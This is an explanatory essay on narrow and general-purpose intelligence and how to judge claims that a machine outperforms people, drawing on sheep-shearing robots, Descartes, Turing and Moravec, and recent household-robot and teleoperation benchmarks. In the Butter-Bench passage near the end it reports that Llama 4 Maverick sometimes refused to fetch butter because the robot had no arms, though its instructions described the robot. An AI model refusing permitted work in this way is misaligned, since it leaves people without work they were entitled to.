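# Narrow and general-purpose intelligence: how to judge a machine that outperforms people at one task

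## Machines built for one task and minds that can turn to many

A sheep-shearing machine can only shear sheep, while a farmer who shears sheep can also cook dinner and mend a fence. The machine is a narrow system, meaning it performs one task, or a small fixed set of tasks, and people have to redesign or retrain it before it can do anything else. The farmer is general-purpose, meaning able to do many different tasks, including ones that nobody planned for. Generality is a matter of degree. A food mixer with five attachments is a little less narrow than a bread slicer, and no farmer can do everything.

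The distinction matters when someone calls a machine superhuman, meaning that it does better than the best people on a stated measure under stated conditions. Computers surpassed everyone at long multiplication decades ago, but hardly anyone took this as evidence that they could do unrelated work, such as running a farm. A superhuman result is good evidence about the ability measured, but its value as evidence about other abilities depends on how the machine achieved it.

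### Hardware and control

It helps to ask whether the hardware, meaning the body or device that does the work, is specialized or general, and separately whether its control was fixed in advance or is worked out during the task. General hardware, such as a pair of hands, a two-armed robot or a computer, can do many tasks depending on what controls it. The controller decides what the hardware does next, and may be a cam (a shaped wheel that pushes a lever at set moments), a program, a trained model or a person. Together, the two questions give four cases.

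| | Control fixed in advance | Control worked out during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Special hardware | A washing machine | A powered shearing handpiece guided by a shearer |
| General hardware | A factory arm repeating one weld | A person at household work |

A washing machine has a drum, a pump and a heater that serve only to wash clothes, and a timer or a small program takes it through its stages. An engineer worked out how to get clothes clean before the machine left the factory, and the machine does no thinking of its own.

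The shearing handpiece is a comb and a moving cutter, with a motor that supplies the cutting speed. It is as specialised as the drum. But sheep differ in shape and they struggle, so the shearer has to guide the cutter, watching, feeling and adjusting on every stroke. Nearly everything that a bystander would call skill comes from the shearer.

A jointed factory arm, by contrast, could paint or stack boxes if somebody fitted another tool and loaded another program, but an arm that repeats one weld uses almost none of that freedom. If the car body arrives ten centimetres to the left, an arm without sensors still welds in the programmed place and misses the joint. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) listed spot welding, spray painting and electronics assembly among the few profitable uses for robots by then.

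A person doing housework has a general-purpose body and works out how to use it as she goes. She might find a glass under a dishcloth, notice that it is cracked, and wrap it in newspaper before putting it in the bin, although nobody gave her a rule for this.

Both questions can have intermediate answers. A washing machine that weighs its load and adjusts the water, for example, works out a little of its own control. The questions should still be kept separate, because people readily take an answer to one as an answer to the other. A robot with two arms and a head looks general, and its body is, but its appearance is no evidence about its controller.

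### Descartes' universal instrument

René Descartes made this argument in Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He imagined a machine that could utter words, asking what you want if you touch it in one place and crying out that you are hurting it if you touch it in another. He granted that such machines might do some things as well as people, or better, but he thought they would fail at others, and that these failures would reveal that they did not act from understanding.

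He argued that reason "is a universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations", whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. Life presents so many situations that a machine made only of such organs would need more of them than anyone could practically fit into it.

Descartes was right to concede that machines could beat people at individual tasks. He expected such machines, so neither a superhuman shearing machine nor a second machine that beat people at cooking would have troubled him. It would take a single machine that could handle whatever situation arose to do that.

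In *God's Machines*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008) reads Descartes as allowing that a bodily mechanism can change with experience. A special-purpose mechanism can then adapt and learn within a restricted domain, so it need not be a rigid list of stimuli and responses. On this reading, showing that a machine learns is not enough to show that it is general. Wheeler also argues, following the Descartes scholar John Cottingham, that the claim of impossibility was an empirical bet rather than a proof. Descartes based it on the mechanisms he knew of, and later engineering could show him wrong.

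### Why universal hardware is not general competence

Descartes did not consider a single mechanism that does a different job when somebody changes its instructions. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described such a mechanism by starting with a human computer, a clerk who calculates by following a book of rules and may not deviate from it. The clerk gets a new book for each new job. In a digital computer, a store replaces the clerk's paper and rule book, an executive unit carries out the individual operations, and a control makes the machine follow the instructions in the right order.

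Turing's claim of universality concerns discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round through three positions, one each second, unless someone holds it with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the positions. Two tables describe the wheel completely. One gives the next state for each present state and lever position, *s′ = f(s, i)*, and the other shows whether the lamp is lit in each state, *o = g(s)*. A computer that stores these tables can predict what the wheel will do, and if it does so fast enough, it can stand in for the wheel. The same reasoning applies to tables of any size. Turing measured a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of its number of possible states, which is about 1.6 for the wheel and about 165,000 for the computer then working at Manchester. Except to gain speed, nobody needs to design a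 new machine for each new calculation.

He attached three conditions: the computer must have enough storage, it must run fast enough, and somebody must program it afresh for each machine it is to mimic. Because of the third condition, universal hardware does not by itself give a machine general competence. A universal computer can run a suitable program if one exists, but people may not know how to write it. A laptop that holds only a chess program is a narrow system, even though its hardware is general.

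Moravec's "universal robot" was the physical counterpart of Turing's computer. He forecast mass-produced machines with wheels, arms and hands that would work in homes rather than factories, cleaning bathrooms, weeding lawns and cooking. Their bodies would be general-purpose, but their control would be fixed, and he expected each application to need its own original software. If the robot banged its elbow while chopping beef in your kitchen, you would have to find it another place to work or ask the software manufacturer for a fix.

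Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver was an early attempt at a single program that could reason about any task. It compared the present state of the world with a goal and planned steps to reduce the difference. Wheeler objects that programs of this kind run into the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out the few facts that matter at the moment from everything a system has stored. He borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch its power source from a room that also contains a bomb. Both are on a wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. Its designers then build a robot that checks every side effect of every plan before it acts. This robot never moves, because the side effects are endless and nearly all of them are irrelevant, such as the change in the number of objects in the room when the power source is removed.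 Rules of thumb about relevance don't remove the difficulty, since the robot must still find the rule that is relevant.

Narrow mechanisms escape the frame problem because they never have to choose what is relevant. Wheeler's example is Barbara Webb's robot model of the female cricket, which finds a mate by steering towards the side where the eardrum vibrates more. Two nerve cells link ear to movement, and their timing matches the rhythm of the male's song, so other sounds don't steer the cricket. The problem returns when a designer tries to build a flexible creature from thousands of such mechanisms. Something has to select the right mechanism at each moment, and this selector looks much like the general reasoner the designer was trying to avoid. Wheeler thought that networks able to reorganise themselves might one day do the selecting, but in 2008 he judged Descartes' challenge "essentially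 unanswered".

### Moravec's paradox

Turing's method for programming a task was to ask someone who does it how they do it, then translate the answer into instructions. This works for long division, but much less well for seeing a cup and picking it up, which people do without being able to explain how.

Moravec described how computers did better at reasoning than at handling objects. By 1965 they could prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs worked at roughly the level of first-year university students, but even the best robots took hours to find a few blocks and lift them off a table, and often failed, which put them well behind a six-month-old baby. The gap remained in 1991, when Carnegie Mellon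 University, where Moravec worked, had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complex and unreliable.

This pattern is called Moravec's paradox. Reasoning that people find hard has been comparatively easy to mechanise, while the seeing and moving that they find effortless has been very hard. Moravec gave rough figures for both. In 1873 William Shanks published 707 digits of pi after several years of work by hand, though a mistake had spoiled every digit past the 527th. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. But Moravec estimated that matching a single human retina would take a billion computations per second, the full power of a leading supercomputer at the time. Overall, he estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a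 person at arithmetic, about equal in very narrow areas such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Survival has depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain have become efficient at it, and people overlook this ability because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it in absolute terms, but until recently they had no competition. This is an explanation after the fact, as Moravec more or less said himself, and the figures are extrapolations from one well-studied circuit. He also did not think the gap was permanent. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that the computer power available to robotics grew about a hundredfold between 1990 and the mid-1990s, and that robots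 then began to do things that had been impossible, such as driving long distances fast.

How hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how much ability a machine needs for it. Grandmaster chess impresses people because few of them can play it, but in 1991 playing at that level did not give a machine the ability to pick up a pawn.

### "Narrow AI" and "artificial general intelligence"

At first, nobody needed a separate term for general artificial intelligence. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* reports the Oxford English Dictionary's finding that the phrase "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a 1955 grant application, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer of research at Dartmouth. Their conjecture covered every aspect of learning and any other feature of intelligence. But according to the AI researcher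 Ben Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, every AI system in practical use until very recently was so clearly narrow that no serious researcher claimed otherwise.

Goertzel (2007) believed he had picked up the term "narrow AI" from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who used "strong AI" as its opposite. A note on Goertzel's website, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, gives two objections to that pairing. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, was narrow but played rather strong chess. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a thesis that John Searle discussed, about whether a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

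The replacement term, "artificial general intelligence", was coined twice. The physicist Mark Gubrud wrote of "advanced artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, now in the Foresight Institute's archive. In about 2002 Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin, apparently unaware of Gubrud's paper, wanted a less provocative book title than "Real AI". New Savanna's *A note on AGI as concept* (2022) reproduces Goertzel's recollection that he emailed friends for ideas and that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel was not very fond of the name. The book came out in 2005, a conference series followed, and the abbreviation AGI spread from there.

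General intelligence still has no agreed definition, but Goertzel offers a practical way to recognize a narrow system. If its context or specification changes even a little, people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure it before it works as well again. He adds that no real system, including a human being, has unlimited generality.

Neither "narrow" nor "general" describes large language models well. These are programs trained on vast quantities of text. Goertzel called those of mid-2023 "closed-scope" because they covered more kinds of task than any individual person but, in his view, could not generalise to contexts very different from their training material. He was promoting a rival approach to AGI, and the models have changed a great deal since, so his judgement needs checking against newer evidence. His distinction is useful either way, because the number of tasks a system covers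 and its ability to go beyond them need separate tests.

### What a judge of a superhuman claim has to ask

If a company announces that its machine shears sheep faster than any living shearer, these questions, asked in order, can help someone judge what the announcement shows.

1. Who does the thinking? It could be a program that responds to the sheep, an engineer who fixed the movements beforehand, or a shearer with a hand on the tool.
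2. How much of the apparent generality lies in the body, and how much in its control? A two-handed robot may be under teleoperation, with a person steering it from a distance and seeing through its cameras.
3. Which people are the comparison? A human baseline is the measured performance of stated people on the same task, and the fastest shearer in the world and an average farmhand give very different ones. It also matters how general those people's own skill is.
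4. How many different tasks can the system do, and how much experience does it need to learn a new one?
5. What happens at the edges of the task, with an unfamiliar breed, a wet fleece or an animal that kicks?
6. Would a generalist, a system made for many jobs, do this job as well as the specialist made for it, and at what cost?
7. What follows for risk, law and work? A machine that can do nothing but shear may still injure an animal or cost a shearer her living, whatever the answers to the other questions.

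## Who does the thinking: the case of sheep-shearing machines

A judge has to decide what counts as the system before asking who does the thinking, because "shearing machine" can mean a cutter in a shearer's hand or a trailer with two robot arms and several people working around it. The following procedure can be used to decide what the system includes.

1. Say where the task begins and ends. Shearing could begin with a woolly sheep in a pen, and end when the sheep is back outside and its fleece is in the right bin.
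2. List everything that has to happen in between, including dull jobs such as catching the sheep and changing a blunt cutter.
3. For each job, write down who or what does it, and who works out how to do it. This may be the machine during the task, its designers beforehand or its operators on the day.
4. Time the human comparison over the same list of jobs.

The fourth step is needed because a machine that does two-thirds of a job can easily seem fast compared with a person who does all of it.

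### The powered handpiece

In the 1880s Frederick Wolseley, a sheep farmer in New South Wales, developed an engine-driven shearing cutter. *The Australian Sheep-Shearing Machine*, a newspaper report of January 1887, describes a trial at Euroka station, near Walgett, that the landowners and managers watching judged an unqualified success. *Wolseley Sheep-Shearing Machine* reports that about three hundred people came to a public trial in New Zealand in February 1888, where a three-horsepower gas engine supplied the power. In the same year Dunlop Station, in New South Wales, completed the first full shearing by machine.

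The engine moved the cutter, and the shearer did everything else. A team at the University of Technology Sydney watched four shearers at work for *Scoping Study on Semi-Autonomous Shearing* (Fitch, Alempijevic and colleagues, 2018). The study describes how shearers use their elbows, knees and free hand to do three things at once: hold the sheep still, stretch its skin so that the cutter does not nick it, and manage the fleece. It puts the number of manipulations in the thousands. The shearer also chooses the path of every stroke, which shearers call a blow, and judges when the gear is blunt. Knowing when to change the gear can take years of experience, according to *Wool Harvesting Innovation*, a web page by Australian Wool Innovation, the research body that woolgrowers fund through a levy.

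A shearer with a powered handpiece might well beat one with hand blades, but that wouldn't be evidence that the handpiece could shear a sheep on its own.

### How the Australian robots worked

James Trevelyan's group at the University of Western Australia built two shearing robots, Oracle and then Shear Magic, and the company Merino Wool Harvesting developed its own. Fitch and colleagues date the first automated shearing strokes to 1975 and repeatable demonstrations of fully automated shearing to the late 1980s. The job needs an unusual combination of abilities, which *Sensing and control for sheep shearing robots* (Trevelyan, 1989) lists as a delicate touch, fast reactions, a large workspace, the strength to carry substantial loads and adaptive control.

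Fitch and colleagues describe how Shear Magic worked. A person first lifted the sheep onto a holder and restrained it. A large mechanism then moved the animal into a convenient position for shearing each part of its body, stretching the skin into an outward curve and exposing wool that was hard to reach.

The robot next needed a model of the sheep's surface. Cameras located the animal, and software estimated the shape of the body under about ten centimetres of fleece. The software represented the shape as parallel, evenly spaced splines (smooth curves through chosen points) and filled in the surface between them. People had to set many of the image thresholds by hand. If the sheep moved while the robot was measuring the height of a shorn patch, the operator had to take the measurement instead.

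An estimate made through ten centimetres of wool isn't accurate enough to guide a blade along skin, so the robot also sensed the skin as it cut. It measured capacitance, which changes with the distance between two surfaces, and electrical resistance. Together, these measurements showed how far the cutter was from the body and when it had begun to cut flesh instead of wool. The robot had to pass a current through the sheep from an electrode on its mouth, and wet wool could distort the readings.

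The controller used these readings to correct the planned blow, moving the cutter closer when the gap grew and away when it shrank. Trevelyan also describes a real-time expert system, a program that applies rules people have written. It took in the current shearing technique, the forces on the cutter and any unusual conditions.

Merino Wool Harvesting's unit was simpler in some respects. *Robot shearing on trial*, a July 1989 report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, describes a self-contained unit on a semi-trailer. The sheep stood on a pedestal, where leg clamps "locked" its muscles to stop it moving. Two robot arms sheared the main fleece. Their sensors followed the skin, and a computer could adjust their path every two centimetres.

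Both robots corrected the cutter's path as they sheared, because nobody could have written down in advance the exact path over a particular sheep. But these corrections were a small share of the thinking. Many of Shear Magic's other movements, such as pushing shorn wool out of the way, were fixed sequences, and the robot could not sense whether they had worked. It repeated a failed action until it reached a set number of attempts.

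| | The machine | Its designers, beforehand | People, on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered handpiece | Moves the cutter | Choose the shape of the comb and cutter | Catch, hold and turn the sheep; choose every blow; notice blunt gear |
| Shear Magic | Estimates the body's shape; keeps the cutter near the skin; turns the sheep | Choose the positions, the shearing techniques and the fixed sequences | Lift and restrain the sheep; measure by hand when needed; readjust after a change of comb; inspect the sheep and finish the job |
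| Merino Wool Harvesting unit | Shears the main fleece; corrects the path | Devise the leg clamps and long-lasting cutters | Shear the belly, crutch, neck and legs; check and sort the fleece |

The crutch is the area around the tail and between the back legs. In both cases the robot left areas that were awkward to reach, and people sheared them.

The choice of sheep also belongs in the list. Trevelyan's trials used average-sized Merinos in good condition, although sheep vary in size, proportions, skin and wool thickness. Whoever picks suitable animals before a trial removes some of the problems that a shearer has to handle as each sheep arrives.

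### One claim with several boundaries

In 1989 Russell Meade of Merino Wool Harvesting told a field day at Lincoln, New Zealand, that the unit could shear 300 sheep in an eight-hour shift, or one every 96 seconds. This agrees with the 90 to 100 seconds a fleece that *Robot shearing on trial* also gives, but it leaves almost no time for stoppages.

Australian Wool Innovation says that shearers can do more than 200 sheep a day in the sheds where it has studied back injuries. Its *High tech approach to help prevent shearing injuries* reports muscle measurements from shearing 250 sheep in one day. A shearer who does 200 in eight hours spends 144 seconds on each sheep, which fits the usual range of two to three minutes. On these numbers, the robot is one and a half times as fast as the shearer.

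Yet the same newspaper report calls the robot "slower than most manual shearers". The report doesn't explain how both statements can be true, but a shearer probably takes under 90 seconds over the main fleece and spends the rest of the time catching the sheep and shearing the parts that the robot leaves.

Farmers pay for a fully shorn sheep, so the calculation has to include the work done by hand. The report does not include the number of people each unit needed, so the last three rows of this table use crew sizes assumed for illustration.

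| What the comparison counts | Robot unit | Shearing by hand | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep per shift, ignoring the wool left for people to remove | 300 | 200 | Robot |
| Time on the main fleece alone | 90–100 seconds | Less, for most shearers | Shearer |
| Human working time per whole sheep, with one person at the unit | 96 seconds | 144 seconds | Robot |
| The same, with two people at the unit | 192 seconds | 144 seconds | Shearer |
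| The same, adding one wool sorter for every two hand shearers | 192 seconds | 216 seconds | Robot |

The third row looks unlikely, since one person would have to load the sheep, shear the belly, crutch, neck and legs, and sort the fleece in 96 seconds. The last two rows are closer to a fair comparison. The final row adds a sorter because the unit's operator checked and sorted the fleece, which a hand shearer leaves to someone else. A small change in the assumed crew would reverse the result, so Meade's figure does not show whether the unit would have saved labour.

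Maintenance also takes time. A shearer with standard gear changed cutters after about nine sheep and combs after about 18. At that rate, a robot shearing 300 sheep in a shift would need around 33 new cutters, and nearly every second of the shift was already taken. The company developed combs with a coating that sharpened the cutter as it ran. Its record in the 1988 season was 800 sheep without a change of comb.

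Meade's estimate of $2.30 a sheep also assumed that each machine, which cost about $250,000, would run two shifts a day. All these figures came from a company that hoped to sell the machine, a year before its planned field trials.

The same care applies to software, where a language model's score can depend on its harness, the surrounding program that gives it tools and instructions.

### Why the robots did not reach the sheds

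Farmers never adopted the robots of this period. Fitch and colleagues say that development stopped abruptly because of a funding crisis in the wool industry, but they also name weaknesses in Shear Magic that more money would not automatically have fixed. It was slower than a human shearer and needed a great deal of supervision. It also had many moving parts, so an ordinary user would probably have struggled to run and maintain it. Some of this complexity made up for the weak computers and sensors of the time. For example, the arm had extra joints so that it could avoid positions where it could not move in some direction. With better planning software, a simpler arm can now avoid those positions.

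Trevelyan proposed keeping the comb as flat and close to the skin as possible so that it would glide without much drag. But the shearers the Sydney team consulted argued that there is a best length of wool to leave on the sheep, and that closer shearing brings no benefit over the animal's life. If they are right, a robot could have cut closer than any shearer without doing the job better.

### Imitating the shearer or changing the task

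In June 2018, the Sydney team held a workshop that brought these shearers together with robot engineers. The group came to think that shearers handle sheep in such an elaborate way because of the limits of the human body. A person can shear only within about the width of the shoulders and so has to keep turning the sheep, whereas a robot arm can reach across more than two metres. A robot that copied the shearer would have to reproduce thousands of manipulations that it might not need. Fitch and colleagues thought that each of these might be a research project of its own.

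They decided to change the task instead. The sheep would lie on its front with its belly supported and its feet off the ground, and the robot would shear only the top half, which carries the most valuable wool. In this position gravity pulls the skin in the direction of the blows, and the shorn wool falls away by itself. The shearers tried the idea the same afternoon with two half-logs held up by four panels. Using one hand in place of a robot arm, they sheared the top half of a sheep without turning it.

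The study describes five levels of robot involvement. At Level 1, a person places the sheep on a stand and shears a first strip along the spine. One or more robots then shear the sides, another person collects the wool, and someone shears the legs, belly, head and crutch. Level 2 adds more stations, so the person shearing the first strip can move on while the slower robots work. At Level 3, a robot shears the first strip. At Level 4, the stand rises and grips the sheep's legs while a person holds its head. At Level 5, a robot holds the head, but a person still shears the legs and belly.

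The step from Level 2 to Level 3 is hard because the robot would have to make the first blow itself, working out the shape of the body from the wool alone. Fitch and colleagues expected this step to need research, and most of the other steps beyond Level 1 to need only engineering. Measuring the human contribution by time would understate it, because the few seconds a shearer spends on the first blow spare the robot one of the hardest problems.

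The team then demonstrated two robot arms moving over a life-size plastic sheep. They had scanned three live sheep with four depth cameras and printed a model that weighed about 11 kilograms. Australian Wool Innovation reports that the project "successfully used robotic technology to mimic the movements of shearing". It did, but the arms carried soft balls instead of cutters, and the model had no wool and could not struggle. The thinking had come from a person, who taught the arms their paths by following lines of blue tape. The demonstration's main purpose was to show that two arms could reach the whole surface, and it did show this.

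Changing the task is often good engineering. A washing machine, for example, does not copy a person scrubbing at a sink. But changing the task also changes what success would show. A robot that perfectly sheared the top half of a prone sheep might be worth buying, but it would not have matched a shearer, who can take a sheep of almost any shape from the pen and shear the whole animal.

Some groups still pursued full automation. Australian Wool Innovation's *Automation could be the way of the future for shearing sheds* announced a four-year project with Ranken Research and Robo Shear to build a prototype that would do the whole job without people. Its target was 1,500 sheep in ten hours, or one every 24 seconds. That is six times the pace of a shearer doing 200 in eight hours, but a target isn't evidence of what a machine can do. The Sydney researchers, meanwhile, moved to work done after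 shearing. According to the University of Technology Sydney, Australian Wool Innovation chose to concentrate first on assessing and sorting the wool in the shed.

### Helping the shearer

Other projects kept the shearer and changed the equipment. The ShearEzy, on sale since 2007, is a platform that clamps the sheep, tips it over and holds it at a height where the shearer can stand upright. The shearing strokes become longer and simpler. Australian Wool Innovation calls the platform a successful alternative and says it can make novice and average shearers more productive than the traditional method does. The organization had invested in the underlying technology, so its praise deserves some caution. But Fitch and colleagues list the ShearEzy among technologies that farmers have not widely accepted and have often abandoned, mainly because of high cost, disappointing productivity and practical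 difficulties.

The design firm 4c Design has worked on a "smart" handpiece with sensors that warn when its front or back is lifting from the skin, which can injure the sheep or cause second cuts (short bits of wool left by shearing the same place twice). The motor could also signal that the gear is getting blunt. In Australian Wool Innovation's *Shearing handpiece to get smart*, the firm's director said the aim was to "de-skill and de-risk" shearing. The shearer would still choose the blows and handle the animal, so most of the judgements would remain with a person, as they did in 1888.

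Shearers in Australia suffer injuries at six times the average rate for all industries, and the Centre for Transformative Work Design argues that technology might do more good by protecting their backs than by replacing them. A tool that protects shearers' backs can be valuable even if it doesn't match their skill.

### Weakening the wool instead of cutting it

The most radical change to the task is to eliminate cutting. In 1997 Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, developed BioClip, an injection that made sheep shed their fleece into a net about a week later. It worked, but few woolgrowers adopted it because fitting and removing the nets took so much labour, according to Australian Wool Innovation's *New biological wool harvesting research*. An assessment of the injection alone would have missed this new work for people.

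Researchers in Adelaide have since tried a different approach, called bioharvesting. They give the sheep an agent that interferes with the hardening of the wool as it grows, which leaves a weak zone in each fibre. In trials the fleece stayed on the sheep without a net for up to ten weeks. Fairly light force could then break it off at the weak zone, leaving a short protective layer of the wool that had grown underneath.

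Weakening the wool replaces some of the shearer's judgement. A shearer has to keep the cutter at the right distance from the skin throughout every blow, but here the position of the weak zone determines how much wool stays on. In *Wool bioharvesting vision shared, but crossbred sheep issues* (Sim, 2023), the project's leader, Phil Hynd, said that a machine for removing the weakened wool could be less "clever" than a robot that has to cut it. He still expected it to need some sensing. Engineers were discussing sensors that would stop the device almost instantly if it met wool that had not fully weakened, because pulling on that wool could damage the skin.

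The simpler machine works on a narrower range of sheep. The agent affects only follicles that are growing wool at the time. Nearly all of a Merino's follicles grow wool continuously, and the treatment has worked consistently on Merinos. In a trial that gave the agent in feed, White Suffolks ate the most of it, but it had no effect on them. It worked better on four crossbreds than on Merinos and failed on another crossbred. A competent shearer can switch between breeds without needing a new agent.

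In 2024 Australian Wool Innovation chose four organisations to build removal devices. According to Stock & Land's *AWI targets 2028 for wool bio-harvesting on Australian farms*, these were expected to be ready for farm tests by the end of 2025. By March 2026 work on the devices had stopped. Australian Wool Innovation's *Bioharvesting wool* describes this as a deliberate pause until researchers settle on an agent, so that engineers can design the machine around it. The next research phase will last three years, which makes the earlier target of 2028 look very optimistic. The pause makes sense if the agent determines how hard the wool is to remove, but it means that nobody can yet time the complete process against a shearer.

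In the laboratory, researchers now grow wool follicles outside the sheep and can test a candidate wool-weakening agent in about two weeks. Australian Wool Innovation's May update, *Wool Industry Consultative Panel (WICP)* (2026), lists wool weakening as the organisation's only current research into alternatives to traditional shearing. It also gives a forecast of 59.3 million sheep to be shorn in Australia in the 2025/26 season, and reports that the organisation had trained more than 750 people in shearing and wool handling by the end of March.

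## Separating the body from its control: robots in the home

A shearing robot differs from a human shearer in both body and control, so when it does worse, either could be the cause. Household robots make it easier to separate the two, because a person can often teleoperate the same robot and try the same chore.

### Keep the robot and change the controller

Suppose a two-armed robot fails to load a dishwasher. An operator then puts on a headset, sees only the robot's camera feed, and loads the dishwasher by moving the robot's arms. The arms, grippers and cameras must have been good enough for the job, so the robot failed because of its control.

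Comparing a human operator with a model is fair only if both control the same robot, with the same objects, starting positions and time limit. The operator should also get no information that the model doesn't get. Someone standing next to the robot would have an advantage, because they could look behind the plates and hear a glass tip over.

| | The robot's own model succeeds | The robot's own model fails |
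|---|---|---|
| The operator succeeds | Body and control are both good enough for this chore | The control is not good enough |
| The operator fails | The operator's interface is probably holding her back | The body, the sensors, the interface or the control could be at fault |

If a human operator can do a chore with the robot and the model can't, the hardware is good enough for a controller with a person's abilities. The hardware may still be poor, because people adapt to bad equipment. An operator who notices that one gripper closes late will soon start closing it early, and the success rate won't show this adjustment. A much simpler controller might have managed the same chore with a better gripper.

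Comparing a human operator with a model on the same robot can't show how much a sense would help if neither of them has it. Teleoperated robots usually give their operators little or no sense of touch. If the operator and the model both fail to fasten a small button, the cause could be the lack of touch, but it could also be the robot's thick fingers or a poor camera angle.

Speed also varies with the interface. In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), operators took 157 seconds on average to fold a towel with the best interface and 234 seconds with a virtual-reality one.

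### What happens when a person takes over

A model trained on a single task can control a robot nearly as well as a human operator. In *Teleopit* (2026), operators used a humanoid robot to put a bottle in a box and succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts. Two models trained on recordings of those 96 successes then did the task without help, succeeding in 18 and 19 of 20 attempts each. Twenty attempts are too few to tell whether the models were as good as the operators or somewhat worse. The robot also handled some bottles of other shapes without more training, but the task was still to put a bottle in a box.

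The gap was wider in *TEAR* (2026), where a vision-language-action model controlled the robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. On a real robot, the model alone completed half of its pick-and-place attempts. When a second program chose moments to hand control to a human operator, the success rate rose to 90%, close to the rate with an operator in control throughout. The operator was in control for only 27.4% of the time, but measuring by time understates the human contribution here, as it did with the shearer's first blow.

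People don't always control robots well. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), thirteen people used a gamepad and a webcam view to make a real robot arm stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. They had three minutes to practise, and an attempt ended after 50 seconds or when an object fell over. They succeeded 34.5% of the time, while a vision-language-action model on its own succeeded 8.3% of the time. When people could override the model at any time, the success rate rose to 77.4%.

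The arm could complete these tasks far more often than either controller managed alone. A judge who saw only the first two figures might have blamed the arm. An operator's score shows the least the hardware can do, and a better interface or controller may raise that score.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation*, found an even larger effect with a five-fingered robot hand. Many systems make the robot's fingers copy the operator's. With one such system, operators turned a cylinder in the robot's hand in 6.7% of attempts and never succeeded with a hammer. Copying the shape of a human grip doesn't account for the forces between the fingers and the object, so the object slips.

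Li and colleagues then used simulation to train a controller that works out the contacts between the fingers and the object. The operator still decides what should happen to the object, showing where it and the fingertips should go, but the controller now determines how each finger should push. With the same hand, success rose to 80% for the cylinder and 66.7% for the hammer, and it averaged 75% over seven tasks.

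Researchers can also keep the controller and change the body. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a model inserted a pipe with one robot arm 93.3% of the time. When researchers moved it to a second arm of the same make and model, it succeeded in one attempt out of ten, probably because of small differences in calibration and setup. Another method reached 30% with 50 new demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes to collect on the second arm. These arms are general-purpose hardware, but the model's skill was largely specific to the first arm. A person would probably need a few attempts to get used to the second arm, but would not have to learn the job again.

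### A language model and a person at the same controls

Some household robots divide their control between two models. A language model plans what to do next, such as fetching the butter, and a vision-language-action model computes the movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) aims to test the language model alone. The researchers' company, Andon Labs, chose a wheeled robot with no arms so that poor grasping could not affect the result.

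The robot had a camera, a laser scanner and mapping software. The language model could make it drive, turn, go to a point on the map, take a photograph or send a message. Three people used the same tools through a web page, without knowing the building or the tasks in advance. *LLM robots can't pass butter*, by Andon Labs, describes them as sitting at a computer and steering the robot exactly as a model would.

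| What the robot had to do | Best score by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages near the door | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in stages of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
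| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 100% |

No model scored best on every task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average among the models, 40%, while the people averaged 95%. Each model tried each task only five times, so the percentages for individual tasks are rough, but the overall gap is too large to be due to chance. The people and the models used the same robot and the same commands, so most of the gap must come from differences in control.

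Several failures had nothing to do with movement. Grok 4 announced a delivery and drove back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could take the butter. Models also drove the robot down stairs until the researchers told them it had wheels. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch the butter because it had no arms, although its instructions described the robot.

The scores can overstate or understate a model's ability. The researchers attributed Claude Opus 4.1's 60% for planning a route in stages to luck, because the robot drifted round a corner after repeated failures. On the package task, the same model correctly suspected one bag, got lost while trying to get a better look and gave up. That counted as a failure, although giving up can be better than a confident wrong answer. The models were faster than the people on every task, but Andon Labs had designed the interface for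 models.

All of these models date from 2025. Andon Labs has since worked with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on Drone-Bench, which tests whether a model can fly a drone to find and follow a target. The task and the machine are different, so Drone-Bench can't show how newer models would perform on the butter task.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models with several robot bodies, mostly in simulation. When the models sent movement commands directly to a simulated arm, the best completed only 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. Success rates rose sharply when the language models could instead supervise a vision-language-action model.

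Most of the skill in that arrangement came from the vision-language-action model, which did better alone on the tasks it knew. The language models sometimes overrode its good movements. But on three new tasks that the vision-language-action model could never complete alone, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant share by correcting it.

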